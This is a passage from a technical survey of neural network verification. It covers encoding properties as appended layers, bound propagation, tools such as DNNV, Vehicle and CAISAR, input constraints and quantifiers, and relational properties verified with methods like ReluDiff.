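N₀ also differs from a max tree in how it shows a violation. N₀ can never be negative, so a violation is always a tie at zero, and the verifier has to count ties as wrong answers. A max tree would return −1 for the second image in the table, which also shows by how much the property fails. Results close to zero can be unreliable. Bunel and colleagues ran several versions of a mixed-integer encoding on 500 collision-detection problems. The versions that stopped at the first solution with an output of zero sometimes reported false counterexamples because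 of large constants in the encoding. Only the version that kept minimising the output got every problem right. DNNV runs the network on each counterexample to check that it does violate the property.

### How bound propagation handles the added layers

An added maximum brings back the weighted averages that prove an "or". When a − b can have either sign, bound propagation replaces the ReLU in b + ReLU(a − b) by its lower line, which has some slope s between 0 and 1. The result is

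max(a, b) ≥ b + s(a − b) = s·a + (1 − s)·b

The slope s of the added ReLU is therefore the weight of the first disjunct. A verifier that tunes its slopes by gradient ascent also tunes the weights, and needs no extra code for disjunctions. The averaging happens before the backward pass reaches the original network, so ReLUs that the disjuncts share can cancel. With the fixed rule from the original CROWN, s is always 0 or 1, so the bound uses only one disjunct. Interval bounds have no slope to tune, which probably explains why the added max layer did worse than explicit weights in the toy experiment by Baharlouei and colleagues.

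More disjuncts don't change this. For max(max(a, b), c), with slope s for the inner ReLU and t for the outer one, the bound is

ts·a + t(1 − s)·b + (1 − t)·c

The weights add up to 1, and the slopes can be chosen to give any such weights. DNNV's sum of ReLUs also yields a weighted sum. Its weights needn't add up to 1, but dividing by their total doesn't change the sum's sign, so with free slopes this encoding can prove the same disjunctions in a single pass.

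An "and" is another matter. The ReLU in b − ReLU(b − a) has a negative coefficient, so the backward pass inserts the upper line, which has no adjustable slope. If b − a lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the bound is

min(a, b) ≥ λa + (1 − λ)b − λ|l|, where λ = u/(u − l)

The last term is a loss that the verifier can't tune away. Take

a = x₁ + 1.2 and b = x₂ + 1.2, for x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]

Both a and b are at least 0.2 everywhere, so bounding them separately proves "a > 0 and b > 0" immediately. If a layer computing their minimum is added instead, b − a ranges from −2 to 2, λ is 1/2, and the loss is 1. The bound becomes (a + b)/2 − 1, which falls to −0.8 at the corner where x₁ and x₂ are both −1. If the verifier repeatedly halves both sides of the square, the bound for the piece at that corner becomes positive only when its side reaches 0.25. Splitting on the added ReLU works immediately,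 because the output is then a in one case and b in the other, but this amounts to doing the two separate proofs again.

It therefore makes sense that α,β-CROWN keeps "and" outside the network, with a separate stack item for each conjunct, even though it supports min and max operations.

In deeper trees the losses build up. To compute λ and l for a minimum near the output, the verifier needs the range of everything below it, which it also gets from relaxations. For example, it has to use the fixed upper line to find the highest value of an inner maximum. A looser range makes the loss at the next minimum larger. Each added ReLU whose sign is undecided is also one more candidate for splitting. The 29 ReLUs of the drone property are few compared with the thousands in an image classifier, but they all sit next to the output, where errors in their ranges directly affect the final bound.

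### Attacking the rewritten network

A robustness property can also be given to an adversarial attack, a method that searches for small input changes that alter a classifier's output. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer originally developed their reduction for this purpose. Attacks work on much larger networks than verifiers do, but most of them can only search for a change of class.

Their main example is DroNet, which receives a camera image from a drone and predicts a steering angle S and a probability P of collision. If P is at most 0.1, the steering angle should stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead. The property can fail on either side, so the reduction creates two problems. For angles of −5 degrees or below, the enlarged network must satisfy

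ReLU(S + 5) + ReLU(P − 0.1) > 0

(This version counts exactly −5 degrees as a violation.) Shriver and colleagues gave five attacks and one random tester an hour per problem, and compared them with verifiers. On 100 driving problems, the attacks found 82 violations, including all 33 that the verifiers found. Two of the attacks found violations of all ten properties tested on DroNet, which has more than 475,000 neurons, while the verifiers couldn't process the network's structure. The verifiers did better on the small ACAS Xu networks, where the attacks and the random tester added only three violations. The median time to find a violation was 16 seconds.

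These results show that the rewriting is useful even where no verifier can run. They don't show that rewritten properties are easy to verify, because an attack's failure to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the property holds.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applies the same tools to physical systems. It trains a network on data from a system and searches the network for violations of a reachability property. DNNF turns the property into robustness problems for the attacks, and DNNV passes the property to verifiers. The network only approximates the system, so any violation still has to be tested on the system itself.

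### How many more verifiers could run?

*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, already let users encode a property as final layers and translated networks for Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and ERAN. DNNV extended the idea to 13 verifiers and was tested on 19 benchmarks, which gives 247 verifier-benchmark pairs. The evaluation excluded 24 pairs in which the networks use activation functions that the verifier doesn't support. Of the remaining 223, verifiers could run 68 on their own and 166 with DNNV. Planet went from 5 benchmarks to 16, and nnenum from 1 to 13.

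These figures measure whether a verifier can start, and a pair counts even if every problem in it times out. They also don't isolate the effect of rewriting properties, because DNNV also translates file formats and simplifies networks, for example by merging a batch normalisation layer (a fixed rescaling of intermediate values) into the convolution before it. At least nine of the 19 benchmarks consist only of local robustness properties, which most of the verifiers can handle without a suffix, so much of the gain there probably comes from translation and simplification.

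In the falsification paper, Shriver and colleagues come closer to measuring the rewriting itself by checking which existing properties the reduction can express. The reduction fully covers 16 of 17 published benchmarks, and the exception concerns a cruise controller's behaviour over time. But they point out that most of these benchmarks contain mainly local robustness properties, so the test wasn't very demanding.

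### When verifiers can't read the added layers

An added layer is useful only if the verifier supports it. Sending the inputs around the network to the suffix creates a second path from input to output, and the four general-purpose verifiers in the falsification study couldn't process networks with several paths. A prefix that rescales each pixel by a different amount can also be a problem. It can be multiplied into a fully connected first layer without changing the architecture, but not into a convolution, which applies the same weights at every position. Shriver and colleagues report that this prevents MIPVerify from running one of the image benchmarks, even with DNNV.

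Even a maximum can be hard to encode. The collision-detection network applies max pooling to a flat list of neurons, and the DNNV paper reports that this operation couldn't be encoded in ONNX. Support has since improved a good deal. The tutorial by Li and colleagues lists minimum, maximum, concatenation and slicing among the supported operations, and a user can write the property in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, as part of the model. Li and colleagues note that switching to a different property usually means changing a few lines of code.

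### Trusting the rewritten network

Adding layers to a network means that the verifier checks a different file from the one that runs on the aircraft or the phone. Daggitt and colleagues make this objection to merging several networks into one model file, and it applies to prefixes and suffixes too. It is less serious for a prefix or suffix, because the original layers stay intact and a short program can extract them and compare them with the deployed file. It is more serious when batch normalisation is merged into a convolution, because this changes the weights. The original and merged networks agree in exact arithmetic but may round differently.

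A mistake in the suffix is more dangerous. Suppose a programming error swapped "pullover" and "sneaker" in the clothing example. The verifier might then prove that "sneaker" scores at least as high as "pullover" whenever the answer is "coat", and report success. DNNV's check on counterexamples wouldn't catch the error, because a successful proof produces no counterexample to check.

Daggitt and colleagues also complain that DNNV's compilation algorithm is unpublished. This seems too harsh for the property reduction, since the extended version of the DNNV paper contains the algorithm and a proof that it preserves the truth of the property. But the proof doesn't cover DNNV's code, which is 8,400 lines of Python.

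A suffix can be checked separately from the network, though. The one in the clothing example has ten inputs and ten ReLUs, so an SMT solver could compare it with the original formula for all possible scores and would quickly find the swapped classes. This check would take little computation compared with verifying an image classifier, and it would remove most of the need to trust the code that built the suffix.

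### Specifications with learned parts

Once a property is a piece of a network, parts of it can be trained. In the stability conditions that Li and colleagues check, the energy-like function V is often a neural network itself. The expression to bound is

F(x) = V(x) − V(next state)

so the specification contains two copies of a trained network, joined to the controller under test.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, a short position paper, propose properties about concepts that people recognise. One example is that anything red and octagonal must be classified as a stop sign. No output of an ordinary classifier stands for "red" or "octagonal", so they obtain these concepts from the trained network with techniques from explainable AI. If each concept has a score that is positive when the concept is present, the property becomes

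max(−red, −octagonal, stop sign) > 0

where "stop sign" is the margin of that class over the others. They want to search for violations by attack, and they sketch an argument that such attacks have a smaller search space than attacks that merely change the class.

A badly trained V makes the stability proof fail, but it can't make an unstable controller pass, because the theorem used in the check holds for any V that meets its conditions, however V was obtained. There is no such theorem for concept scores. If the score for "octagonal" is negative for a sign partly covered by snow, the property is true of that image whatever the classifier answers, so a proof that includes the image doesn't guarantee that the classifier recognises the sign.

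## Which input sets, variables and quantifiers can a query contain?

Appended layers can express almost any condition on a network's outputs, but a specification also has to describe the inputs it covers. Bound propagation works best on a box, but the inputs an engineer wants to cover often don't form one. For example, inputs may share a budget, so a high value of one rules out a high value of another. The specification may also be written in feet and radians while the network takes scaled numbers. Or the property may require that every situation have a suitable response, which takes both "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers.

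### Inputs that depend on each other

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are two shares of a budget. Each lies between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 1, so the input set is a triangle covering half of the unit square. The property to prove is

F = 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ > 0

The property holds on the triangle, where F is at least 0.5. It is false on the whole square, because F has a minimum of −0.5 at the corner where both inputs are 1, so no splitting or tighter relaxation will prove it for the square.

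Tools that use linear programming, such as Planet, nnenum and NNV, can add x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 as another row and get 0.5, but they have to run the solver again for every neuron whose range they need.

Linear bound propagation can get the same number with a multiplier. The constraint's slack, 1 − x₁ − x₂, is never negative on the triangle, so subtracting it from F gives a valid lower bound there:

F ≥ F − (1 − x₁ − x₂) = 0.5

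The right-hand side is 0.5 at every point of the square, so the verifier can minimise it over the box as usual. It may also subtract β times the slack, for any β ≥ 0. The minimum over the square is then β − 0.5 for β up to 1 and 1.5 − β for larger β, so the best choice is β = 1, which makes the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ zero.

Zhou and colleagues, whose clipping method uses such multipliers, show that for a single constraint the verifier only has to consider β = 0 and the values at which some input's coefficient reaches zero. It computes one candidate per input, sorts them and picks the right one, which takes on the order of n log n steps for n inputs. They point out that this is the greedy solution to a knapsack problem. The greedy method starts at the corner of the box where F is lowest. If that corner violates the constraint, the method moves inputs to repair the violation, starting with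 those that raise F least per unit of violation removed, until the constraint holds. In the example, the corner (1, 1) exceeds the budget by 1, and removing the excess raises F from −0.5 to 0.5.

With several constraints, adjusting one multiplier at a time can stall before reaching the best combination, because the bound is not a smooth function of the multipliers. The result is still valid, since any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound.

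A third option is to shrink the box to the part that the constraint allows. In the example, this helps only after splitting, because the square is already the smallest box around the triangle. If the verifier cuts the square into four vertical strips, x₂ only has to go up to 0.5 in the strip from x₁ = 0.5 to x₁ = 0.75, and F is at least 0.25 there. The other three strips give the same bound.

| Method | Lower bound for F in the example | Work per bound | Used in |
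|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program with the constraint as a row | 0.5 | one solver run | Planet, nnenum, NNV |
| Multiplier for the constraint | 0.5 | sorting one candidate per input | α,β-CROWN ("complete clipping") |
| Shrinking the box | −0.5 on the square, 0.25 after four strips | one formula per input | α,β-CROWN ("relaxed clipping") |

The constraint can also tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. Suppose a hidden ReLU receives z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.2. On the square, z ranges from −1.2 to 0.8, so the neuron is unstable, but on the triangle z never exceeds −0.2, so the neuron is always off. A verifier that applies the multiplier only to the final output keeps an unnecessarily loose relaxation of this neuron. Complete clipping therefore also applies multipliers to the ranges of selected hidden neurons. Relaxed clipping re-evaluates saved linear bounds on the smaller box. In an example with three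 hidden layers, Zhou and colleagues report that this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for propagating the bounds again.

In the experiments, tighter bounds didn't always save time. On ACAS Xu, complete clipping needed 1.5 million subproblems and relaxed clipping 3.1 million, but relaxed clipping was slightly faster (151 seconds against 169). On a benchmark of networks for computer systems, complete clipping took more than twice as long (2,846 seconds against 1,194). Complete clipping was faster on a controller benchmark, where it reduced the number of subproblems from 92 million to 5 million and the time from 99 to 84 seconds.

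The constraints in these experiments come from the search, as bounds on outputs or as neuron splits. Zhou and colleagues write that the method can also take constraints from other sources. These could include a user's own polytope, but the user first has to get it into the tool. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) states that existing verifiers usually assume a conjunction of linear constraints on the inputs, which would cover the triangle. However, the parsers that many VNN-COMP tools share read only boxes.

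A user can get around this with appended layers that exempt every point outside the triangle, as in Shriver and colleagues' reduction. The property becomes

F > 0 or x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0, for all x in the square

With equal weights, the average of the two expressions is 0.25 everywhere, which proves the "or" in one pass. The multiplier β is the ratio of the two weights.

### Variables that the network never sees

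An SMT-LIB file can declare as many variables as its author likes. A VNN-LIB query can mention only the inputs, outputs and hidden tensors of its networks. Daggitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network f that has two inputs and one output, and the question of whether there are numbers a₀ and a₁ such that

a₀ > 0, a₁ > 0 and f([a₀ + a₁, a₀ − a₁]) > 0

They call a₀ and a₁ user variables, and the network's inputs x₀, x₁ and output y network variables. In SMT-LIB, one declares all five and adds two equations, x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁. VNN-LIB has no place for a₀ and a₁, so somebody has to solve the equations for them:

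a₀ = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and a₁ = (x₀ − x₁)/2

Substituting these into the conditions gives a query that contains only network variables: x₀ + x₁ > 0, x₀ − x₁ > 0 and y > 0. Daggitt and colleagues explain that the restriction exists because most verifiers propagate a set of values forward from the network's inputs, so the calculation cannot include a variable that comes before the inputs.

The substitution changes the shape of the input set. If a₀ and a₁ each range from 0 to 1, the set is a box in those variables. In terms of x₀ and x₁, it is a rotated square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). The smallest box around it has twice its area. A query that started with independent variables now has a polytope as its input set, and a tool that accepts only boxes can't take it directly.

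Changes of unit are the most common reason for user variables, and they don't cause this problem. Each variable is scaled separately, so a box in physical units is still a box in network units. For example, Property 1 of ACAS Xu covers intruders at least 55,947.7 feet away, which becomes x₀ ≥ 0.6 after scaling. The network's output is also scaled, so the limit of 1,500 on the score for "clear of conflict" becomes about 3.99.

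Cordeiro and colleagues call the function from real-world quantities to network inputs an embedding, and the mismatch between those quantities and the inputs the embedding gap. The gap also causes problems when the network is one component of a larger program, because a proof about the whole program, usually written in an interactive theorem prover, concerns distances and speeds, while the verifier's result concerns scaled inputs. *Vehicle* (2024) adds that the scaled property is often impossible for a person to interpret and may involve hundreds of thousands of inputs, so people are reluctant to write it in a theorem prover by hand.

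### How Vehicle removes the user's variables

Vehicle lets its users write properties with their own variables and quantifiers, and its compiler produces the VNN-LIB queries. Take the property that f([a₀ + a₁, a₀ − a₁]) ≤ 0 for all positive a₀ and a₁. Daggitt and colleagues' algorithm handles it in five steps:

1. It turns "for all" into "there is" by negating the property, and records that a solution now means the property is false. It moves every "not" inward until it reaches a comparison and reverses it, so "not f(…) ≤ 0" becomes "f(…) > 0".
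2. It replaces each use of the network with new network variables. Here f(…) becomes y, and the compiler adds the equations x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁.
3. It solves the equations for the user variables and substitutes the solutions everywhere. If an "or" contains different equations for a variable, it makes a separate case for each solution.
4. It merges copies of the network that must receive the same input.
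5. It writes the remaining constraints as VNN-LIB queries and arranges them in a tree of "and"s and "or"s.

Step 3 has to be fast for large inputs, but general methods for solving n linear equations take on the order of n³ steps, or about 480 million for an image with 784 pixels. The compiler therefore tries to solve for whole arrays first. In a robustness property, the network's input x is a given image c plus a noise array p, so the compiler rearranges x = c + p into p = x − c for all pixels at once. Only if no equation for the whole array exists does it try single rows, and then single numbers.

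Step 4 matters because each extra copy of a network may increase the verifier's running time exponentially, and even a property as simple as "f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1" produces two copies in step 2. Comparing the text of the inputs would miss some duplicates, because a property may use f(u) and f(v) and state elsewhere that u = v. The compiler therefore waits until it has removed the user variables, then groups the inputs that the remaining equations force to be equal. In the paper's main example, this reduces four copies to two.

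The tree in step 5 lets a property combine several queries. Suppose that f must reach 2 for some input and must stay between 1 and 3 for every input. The first part is true if its query has a solution, and the second is true if its query has none. The compiler described in *Vehicle* (2022) rejected any property that contained both "for some" and "for every" quantifiers. The newer algorithm accepts this property because neither quantifier is inside the other.

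Daggitt and colleagues compiled the ACAS Xu properties in under half a second. They also timed the compilation of local robustness and monotonicity for networks with 100 to 6,000 inputs, and the time grew linearly with the number of inputs. No compiler could do fundamentally better, because the queries themselves grow linearly. When they forced the compiler to treat every number separately, compiling the robustness property became impractical even for fairly small networks. These two properties suit the method well because one equation removes each array of user variables. The algorithm would be far slower in the worst case, which is a dense set of equations between individual numbers. Daggitt and colleagues consider such cases rare, which seems right for the properties published so far.

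The timings cover compilation only. Monotonicity queries use two copies of a network, and other queries may contain sums of inputs, so a verifier needs to support more than the common parser subset to read them. The command in Vehicle's documentation produces queries for Marabou, which accepts such constraints. When the verifier finds a solution, the user gets back values of the original variables, so a counterexample for ACAS Xu is in feet and radians.

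### CAISAR puts the arithmetic into the network

CAISAR's language, WhyML, also lets users write a property with their own variables and apply a network to an expression. CAISAR adds the expression to the network as extra operations instead of solving for the variables, which become the inputs of a larger network. For f([a₀ + a₁, a₀ − a₁]), the larger network computes the sum and the difference before applying f. If a₀ and a₁ each lie between 0 and 1, its input set is still a box. This automates the prefix layers described earlier, and CAISAR can add arithmetic on outputs in the same way.

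Some verifiers handle networks with built-in scaling poorly. Alberti and colleagues tested each of the ten ACAS Xu properties on one network, first in scaled units and then in physical units with the scaling built into the network. PyRAT proved six properties in the first form and two in the second, and ran out of time on the rest. nnenum settled all ten in the first form. In the second, it settled seven at nearly the same speed and crashed on three because of a bug in its ONNX parser. Marabou couldn't read the enlarged networks because it lacked the operation that joins separate values into one array. Its Python interface could read them, but reported counterexamples to Properties 4, 5 and 9, which hold. Alberti and colleagues reported the inconsistency to Marabou's developers.

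The scaling is linear and adds no relaxation error, so in principle it shouldn't make the proofs harder. Alberti and colleagues attribute some of the overhead to CAISAR's handling of arrays. CAISAR splits each array into single numbers and then rejoins them, but verifiers are optimised for whole arrays. A more compact prefix would probably reduce the overhead. With Vehicle's method, the verifier receives the original network and, for ACAS Xu, the same boxes as in the hand-written queries, so the physical units add no verification work.

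### When the compiler can't solve for a variable

Vehicle's method requires the compiler to work backward from network inputs to user variables, while a prefix layer only has to compute forward. This matters when the number of user variables differs from the number of inputs.

Suppose a single number t brightens all 784 pixels of an image. The compiler can solve for t using the first pixel, but the other 783 equations remain, each relating another pixel to the first. The query is correct, but its input set is a line segment in 784-dimensional space. A box around that segment lets every pixel change independently, which makes the property much stronger than the user intended. The brightness prefix described earlier avoids this because t is its only input.

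A query can also have more user variables than the network has inputs, as in f([a₀ + a₁]), where the network has one input and a₀ and a₁ are both positive. The compiler uses its only equation, x₀ = a₀ + a₁, to replace a₀ with x₀ − a₁, but a₁ remains. The conditions reduce to x₀ > 0, but deriving this requires eliminating a₁ from inequalities. The published algorithm uses only equations to eliminate variables, so it stops with an error.

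Whether the compiler can handle a nonlinear expression depends on its equation solver. If the network's input is a², a linear solver fails, but a quadratic solver finds two solutions, a = √x₀ and a = −√x₀, and creates a case for each. VNN-LIB has no square root, so the compiler must restate the other conditions on a without one, for example by turning a > 1 into x₀ > 1. An earlier version of Vehicle's documentation, *Verifying a specification*, ruled out even conditions such as x·x > 2 on a user's variable. The new algorithm allows them, though Daggitt and colleagues note that few verifiers accept the resulting nonlinear constraints.

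CAISAR could in theory handle any expression that ONNX has operations for. Its developers restrict it to simple linear arithmetic because verifiers rarely support the more unusual operations, such as the conditional "if" operator.

Rearranging equations can also introduce rounding errors. Daggitt and colleagues guarantee that their algorithm is correct for floating-point numbers only if the equation solver is also correct for them, and a solver that uses ordinary algebra does not meet that condition.

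### "For every … there is …"

Quantifiers over a short list, such as "for every class i", cause no difficulty. Vehicle expands this one into an "and" with one entry per class. "For every x and every x′", as in monotonicity, causes no difficulty either. Quantifiers become difficult when "there is" comes after "for every" and both range over infinitely many values.

Suppose a network f(x, u) predicts how safe a robot will be if it is in state x and takes action u, with positive values meaning safe. Both x and u lie between −1 and 1. The property requires a safe action in every state:

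for every x there is a u such that f(x, u) > 0

As a simple example, let f(x, u) = 0.5 − |x − u|. The property is true because the action u = x gives f(x, u) = 0.5 for every x.

A violation would be a state x in which f(x, u) ≤ 0 for every action u. A satisfiability query can't express this, because the verifier picks x and u together. If the query is f(x, u) ≤ 0, the verifier may return x = 0 and u = 1, which isn't a violation because u = 0 is safe in the same state. If the query is f(x, u) > 0, the verifier may return x = 0 and u = 0, which shows only that one state has a safe action.

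For networks made of linear layers and ReLUs, an algorithm can always eliminate the inner quantifier by replacing "there is a u" with an equivalent combination of linear inequalities in x. In the example, these are x > −1.5 and x < 1.5. But the algorithm needs the network's weights, which a VNN-LIB query doesn't contain, and its result can be exponentially long. Because networks can encode arbitrary Boolean formulas, most computer scientists would expect any general method of translating into a single query to produce very long queries in some cases.

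The usual way out is to say how to choose u. If g is a rule that picks an action for each state, the property follows from

f(x, g(x)) > 0, for all x in the box

This is an ordinary bounding problem about a larger network, and g can itself be a trained controller. With g(x) = x, the expression is 0.5 everywhere. The new property is stronger than the original, so it can fail because g is a poor rule even when the original holds.

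One can also replace the set of actions with a short list. With the actions −2/3, 0 and 2/3, every state is within 1/3 of some action, so at least one of the three gives a value of 1/6 or more. The property becomes an "or" of three inequalities, with one copy of the network for each action. If the original property is true and f is continuous, as ReLU networks are, some finite list is enough, but it may have to be very long if u has many components.

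A program can build the list with ordinary queries. It first looks for a state in which no action on the list is safe, then fixes that state and looks for a safe action. If there is none, the property is false. Otherwise, the program adds the action to the list and starts again. Daggitt and colleagues describe the restriction on alternating quantifiers as an unavoidable result of current solver technology. This is true of single queries and of a tree of queries that the compiler completes before any verifier runs, but less clearly true of a tool that can choose its next query based on the last answer.

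The documentation page *Vehicle's Quantifiers* gives a different example of a property that Vehicle rejects, which is that a network reaches every possible output:

for every y there is an x such that f(x) = y

A finite list of inputs can't prove that a network reaches every value from 0 to 1, because it produces only finitely many outputs. But if the network is continuous, has one output and takes its inputs from a box, the property holds exactly when some input gives an output of at most 0 and another gives an output of at least 1. The output then takes every value in between along the line segment connecting the two inputs. Two ordinary queries can therefore settle the property without nested quantifiers. This doesn't work with two or more outputs, because a continuous function can then go around a value without reaching it.

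### Do SMT solvers with quantifiers help?

SMT-LIB can express the robot property directly, and solvers such as Z3 and cvc5 (the successor to CVC4) accept nested quantifiers over linear arithmetic. CAISAR can translate networks for both solvers, but Alberti and colleagues write that CAISAR doesn't directly support alternating quantifiers.

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes a method that covers nested quantifiers in theory. It writes each real number as an infinite string of digits and builds an automaton, a simple machine that reads such strings and accepts exactly those that satisfy the formula. It then adds the quantifiers one at a time, from the inside out. For "there is a u", the automaton guesses the digits of u instead of reading them. For "there is no u", the method must also build an automaton that accepts exactly the strings the previous one rejects,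 and this new automaton can be exponentially larger.

In practice, general SMT solvers could probably handle queries with nested quantifiers only for very small networks. Z3 and CVC4 failed on Katz and colleagues' ACAS Xu queries, which had no nested quantifiers. Adding one makes the problem harder because the solver has to rule out every action for a state before it can report a violation.

Vehicle users can still write such a property and use it elsewhere. The current version of *Vehicle's Quantifiers* lists quantifiers over infinite sets as partly supported for verification, but fully supported for training and for export to four theorem provers, including Agda and Isabelle. A theorem prover accepts nested quantifiers, but a person then has to supply the proof. For the robot, that person could choose the rule g by hand and leave only the inequality f(x, g(x)) > 0 to a neural network verifier.

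## Can a verifier compare two networks, or two runs of one network?

Checking a property that begins "for every x and every x′" takes two runs of the network, one on x and one on x′, although the property doesn't need nested quantifiers. A verifier built on linear bounds can check such a relational property if someone first merges the two runs into one larger network, but the resulting bounds are often useless, even when the two runs are nearly identical. Newer tools get much better bounds by tracking the difference between the runs at every neuron.

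### Properties that compare runs

Take a network f with one output. It is monotone in input i if raising that input never lowers the output:

for all x, x′ in X: if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every other j, then f(x′) ≥ f(x)

Global robustness requires similar inputs to give similar outputs everywhere in X:

for all x, x′ in X: if |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ δ for every j, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, whose actions shouldn't change drastically between similar situations.

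Individual fairness requires the same decision for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex. Suppose that s is the protected attribute, z is everything else about the person, and a positive output means approval:

for all z, s, s′: f(z, s) > 0 exactly when f(z, s′) > 0

Looser versions also let z change slightly.

Equivalence compares two networks on the same input. Engineers need it when they have checked a network f and then compress or retrain it, which gives a new network g. One version limits how far the outputs may differ, and another requires the same answer:

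for all x in X: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε

for all x in X: f and g give their highest score to the same class

Two classifiers are ε-equivalent if their scores differ by at most ε on every input considered, and Top-1 equivalent if they always choose the same class. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) points out that ε-equivalent classifiers may not be Top-1 equivalent, because a small change in the scores can change which class ranks first. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) suggests also using equivalence to check whether the order in which software blurs and rotates an image ever affects how the image is classified.

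Monotonicity, global robustness and fairness can't be written as a condition on single runs, even one that involves both the input and the output. A network with a constant output has all three properties, whatever the constant is. A single-run condition that holds for all such networks must permit every output at every input, so it holds for every network, including those that lack these properties.

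Equivalence is different because the second network, g, is known in advance. The condition could include g as a formula, but the formula would need a case for each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs in g, and the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Unless the query format can declare both networks, as VNN-LIB 2.0 can, someone has to merge them into one network first.

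### Merging two runs into one model

A merged model, or product network, runs both copies side by side. Where a layer of f has the weight matrix W, the merged layer has W twice on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the copies don't affect each other. A last layer then subtracts one output from the other:

D = f(x′) − f(x)

Monotonicity becomes D ≥ 0 and global robustness becomes −ε ≤ D ≤ ε, which are ordinary bounding problems. For equivalence, both halves of the merged model read the same input, and the last layer computes g(x) − f(x). Fairness depends on the signs of the two outputs, so the merged model has to keep both outputs. A violation is a pair in which one output is positive and the other isn't. By symmetry, the verifier only needs to look for pairs in which the first output is the positive one.

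Top-1 equivalence takes more work to prove. It fails if, on some input, f ranks a class k first and g ranks another class j above k. With ten classes, the verifier must rule this out for 90 pairs (k, j).

### Turning pairs of nearby inputs into a box

Suppose f has one input between 0 and 1, and the property covers pairs of inputs with |x − x′| ≤ 0.1. These pairs form a narrow diagonal band in the unit square. The smallest box around the band is the whole square, which also contains the pair x = 0, x′ = 1. If f(x) = 2x, each copy's output ranges from 0 to 2, so bounding the copies separately puts their difference in [−2, 2].

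A change of variables solves this. Write x′ = x + d, with x in [0, 1] and d in [−0.1, 0.1]. The pairs (x, d) form a box, and a prefix layer can compute x + d for the second copy. The difference is now

2x − 2(x + d) = −2d

which lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. These limits are exact. (A verifier that accepts linear constraints on its inputs can get the same numbers from the original variables with a multiplier.)

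But the new box also contains pairs that the property doesn't cover. If x = 0 and d = −0.1, the second copy receives −0.1, which is outside the domain. A proof is still valid, since it covers all the original pairs and a few more, but a counterexample may be spurious. For example,

f(x) = 2x + 10 ReLU(−x)

equals 2x on [0, 1] but has the value 0.8 at −0.1. The verifier would report that the inputs 0 and −0.1 give outputs 0.8 apart, although no permitted pair differs by more than 0.2. Clamping the second input removes the error:

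x′ = min(max(x + d, 0), 1)

This rewriting is exact because clamping never moves x + d further from x, and every permitted pair still occurs for some d. It adds two ReLUs per input.

For monotonicity, a small range for d is enough. If raising an input by up to 0.1 never lowers the output anywhere in the domain, a larger increase can't lower it either, because it is a series of steps of at most 0.1. Strict fairness needs no substitution. Both copies receive the common part z, and s and s′ vary independently, so the triples (z, s, s′) already form a box.

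### What goes wrong when the copies are relaxed separately

The bounds can still be poor when the inputs form a box. The simplest monotone network is a single ReLU, and proving that it is monotone means proving

ReLU(x + d) − ReLU(x) ≥ 0, for x in [−1, 1] and d in [0, 0.1]

This is true because x + d is never less than x. Both ReLUs are unstable. Bound propagation replaces the first by its lower line, s(x + d), and the second by its upper line, (x + 1)/2. The result is

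(s − 1/2)x + sd − 1/2

With the best slope, s = 1/2, the minimum is −0.5. Planet's linear program also gives −0.5, at x = 0 and d = 0, where the relaxation allows the first ReLU to output 0 and the second 0.5 even though both have the same input. So the bound stays at −0.5 even if d is always 0 and the two runs are identical.

One split at x = 0 completes the proof. For x ≥ 0, both ReLUs are active and the difference is d, which is never negative. For x ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at least 0. But in a larger network, every pair of unstable neurons can cause the same loss, so the verifier may have to split many neurons.

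In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) merged a network with an exact copy of itself and used existing tools to try to prove that the two outputs are equal up to a small ε. DeepPoly couldn't prove it however long it ran, because it doesn't split the input box. ReluVal, which combines interval bounds with such splits, timed out after several hours.

### Bounding the difference at each neuron

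ReluDiff proves the same property in less than a second. It steps through both networks together and tracks a range for the difference between each neuron and its counterpart. It uses two rules to propagate these ranges from layer to layer.

The first rule is for the linear part. If the weights are W in the old network and W′ in the new one, and the neurons in the previous layer output y and y′, then

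W′y′ − Wy = W′(y′ − y) + (W′ − W)y

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference between the weights. For two copies of one network on the same input, both terms are zero in every layer, which proves the outputs are equal.

The second rule is for the ReLUs. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or increases the gap between them. If a − b lies between l and u, then

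min(l, 0) ≤ ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) ≤ max(u, 0)

In the monotonicity example, a − b is d, which lies between 0 and 0.1, so the difference between the two ReLUs also lies between 0 and 0.1. This proves the property without a split. (The published algorithm distinguishes nine cases, according to whether each neuron is always active, always inactive or unstable. When both are unstable and the difference can have either sign, it uses a looser upper limit, because Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved the tighter one.)

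Their main example rounds the weights of a small network to whole numbers. One hidden neuron receives 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ before rounding and 2x₁ − 2x₂ afterwards, so the difference is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂. With x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 5, the difference lies between 0.5 and 1.1. After the ReLU it lies between 0 and 1.1, whereas the original neuron's output can reach 9.3. The table shows how this affects the bounds on the difference between the final outputs.

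| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| ReluVal on each network, then subtract | −25.76 to 22.93 |
| ReluVal on the merged network | −21.36 to 19.13 |
| ReluDiff | −0.53 to 6.81 |

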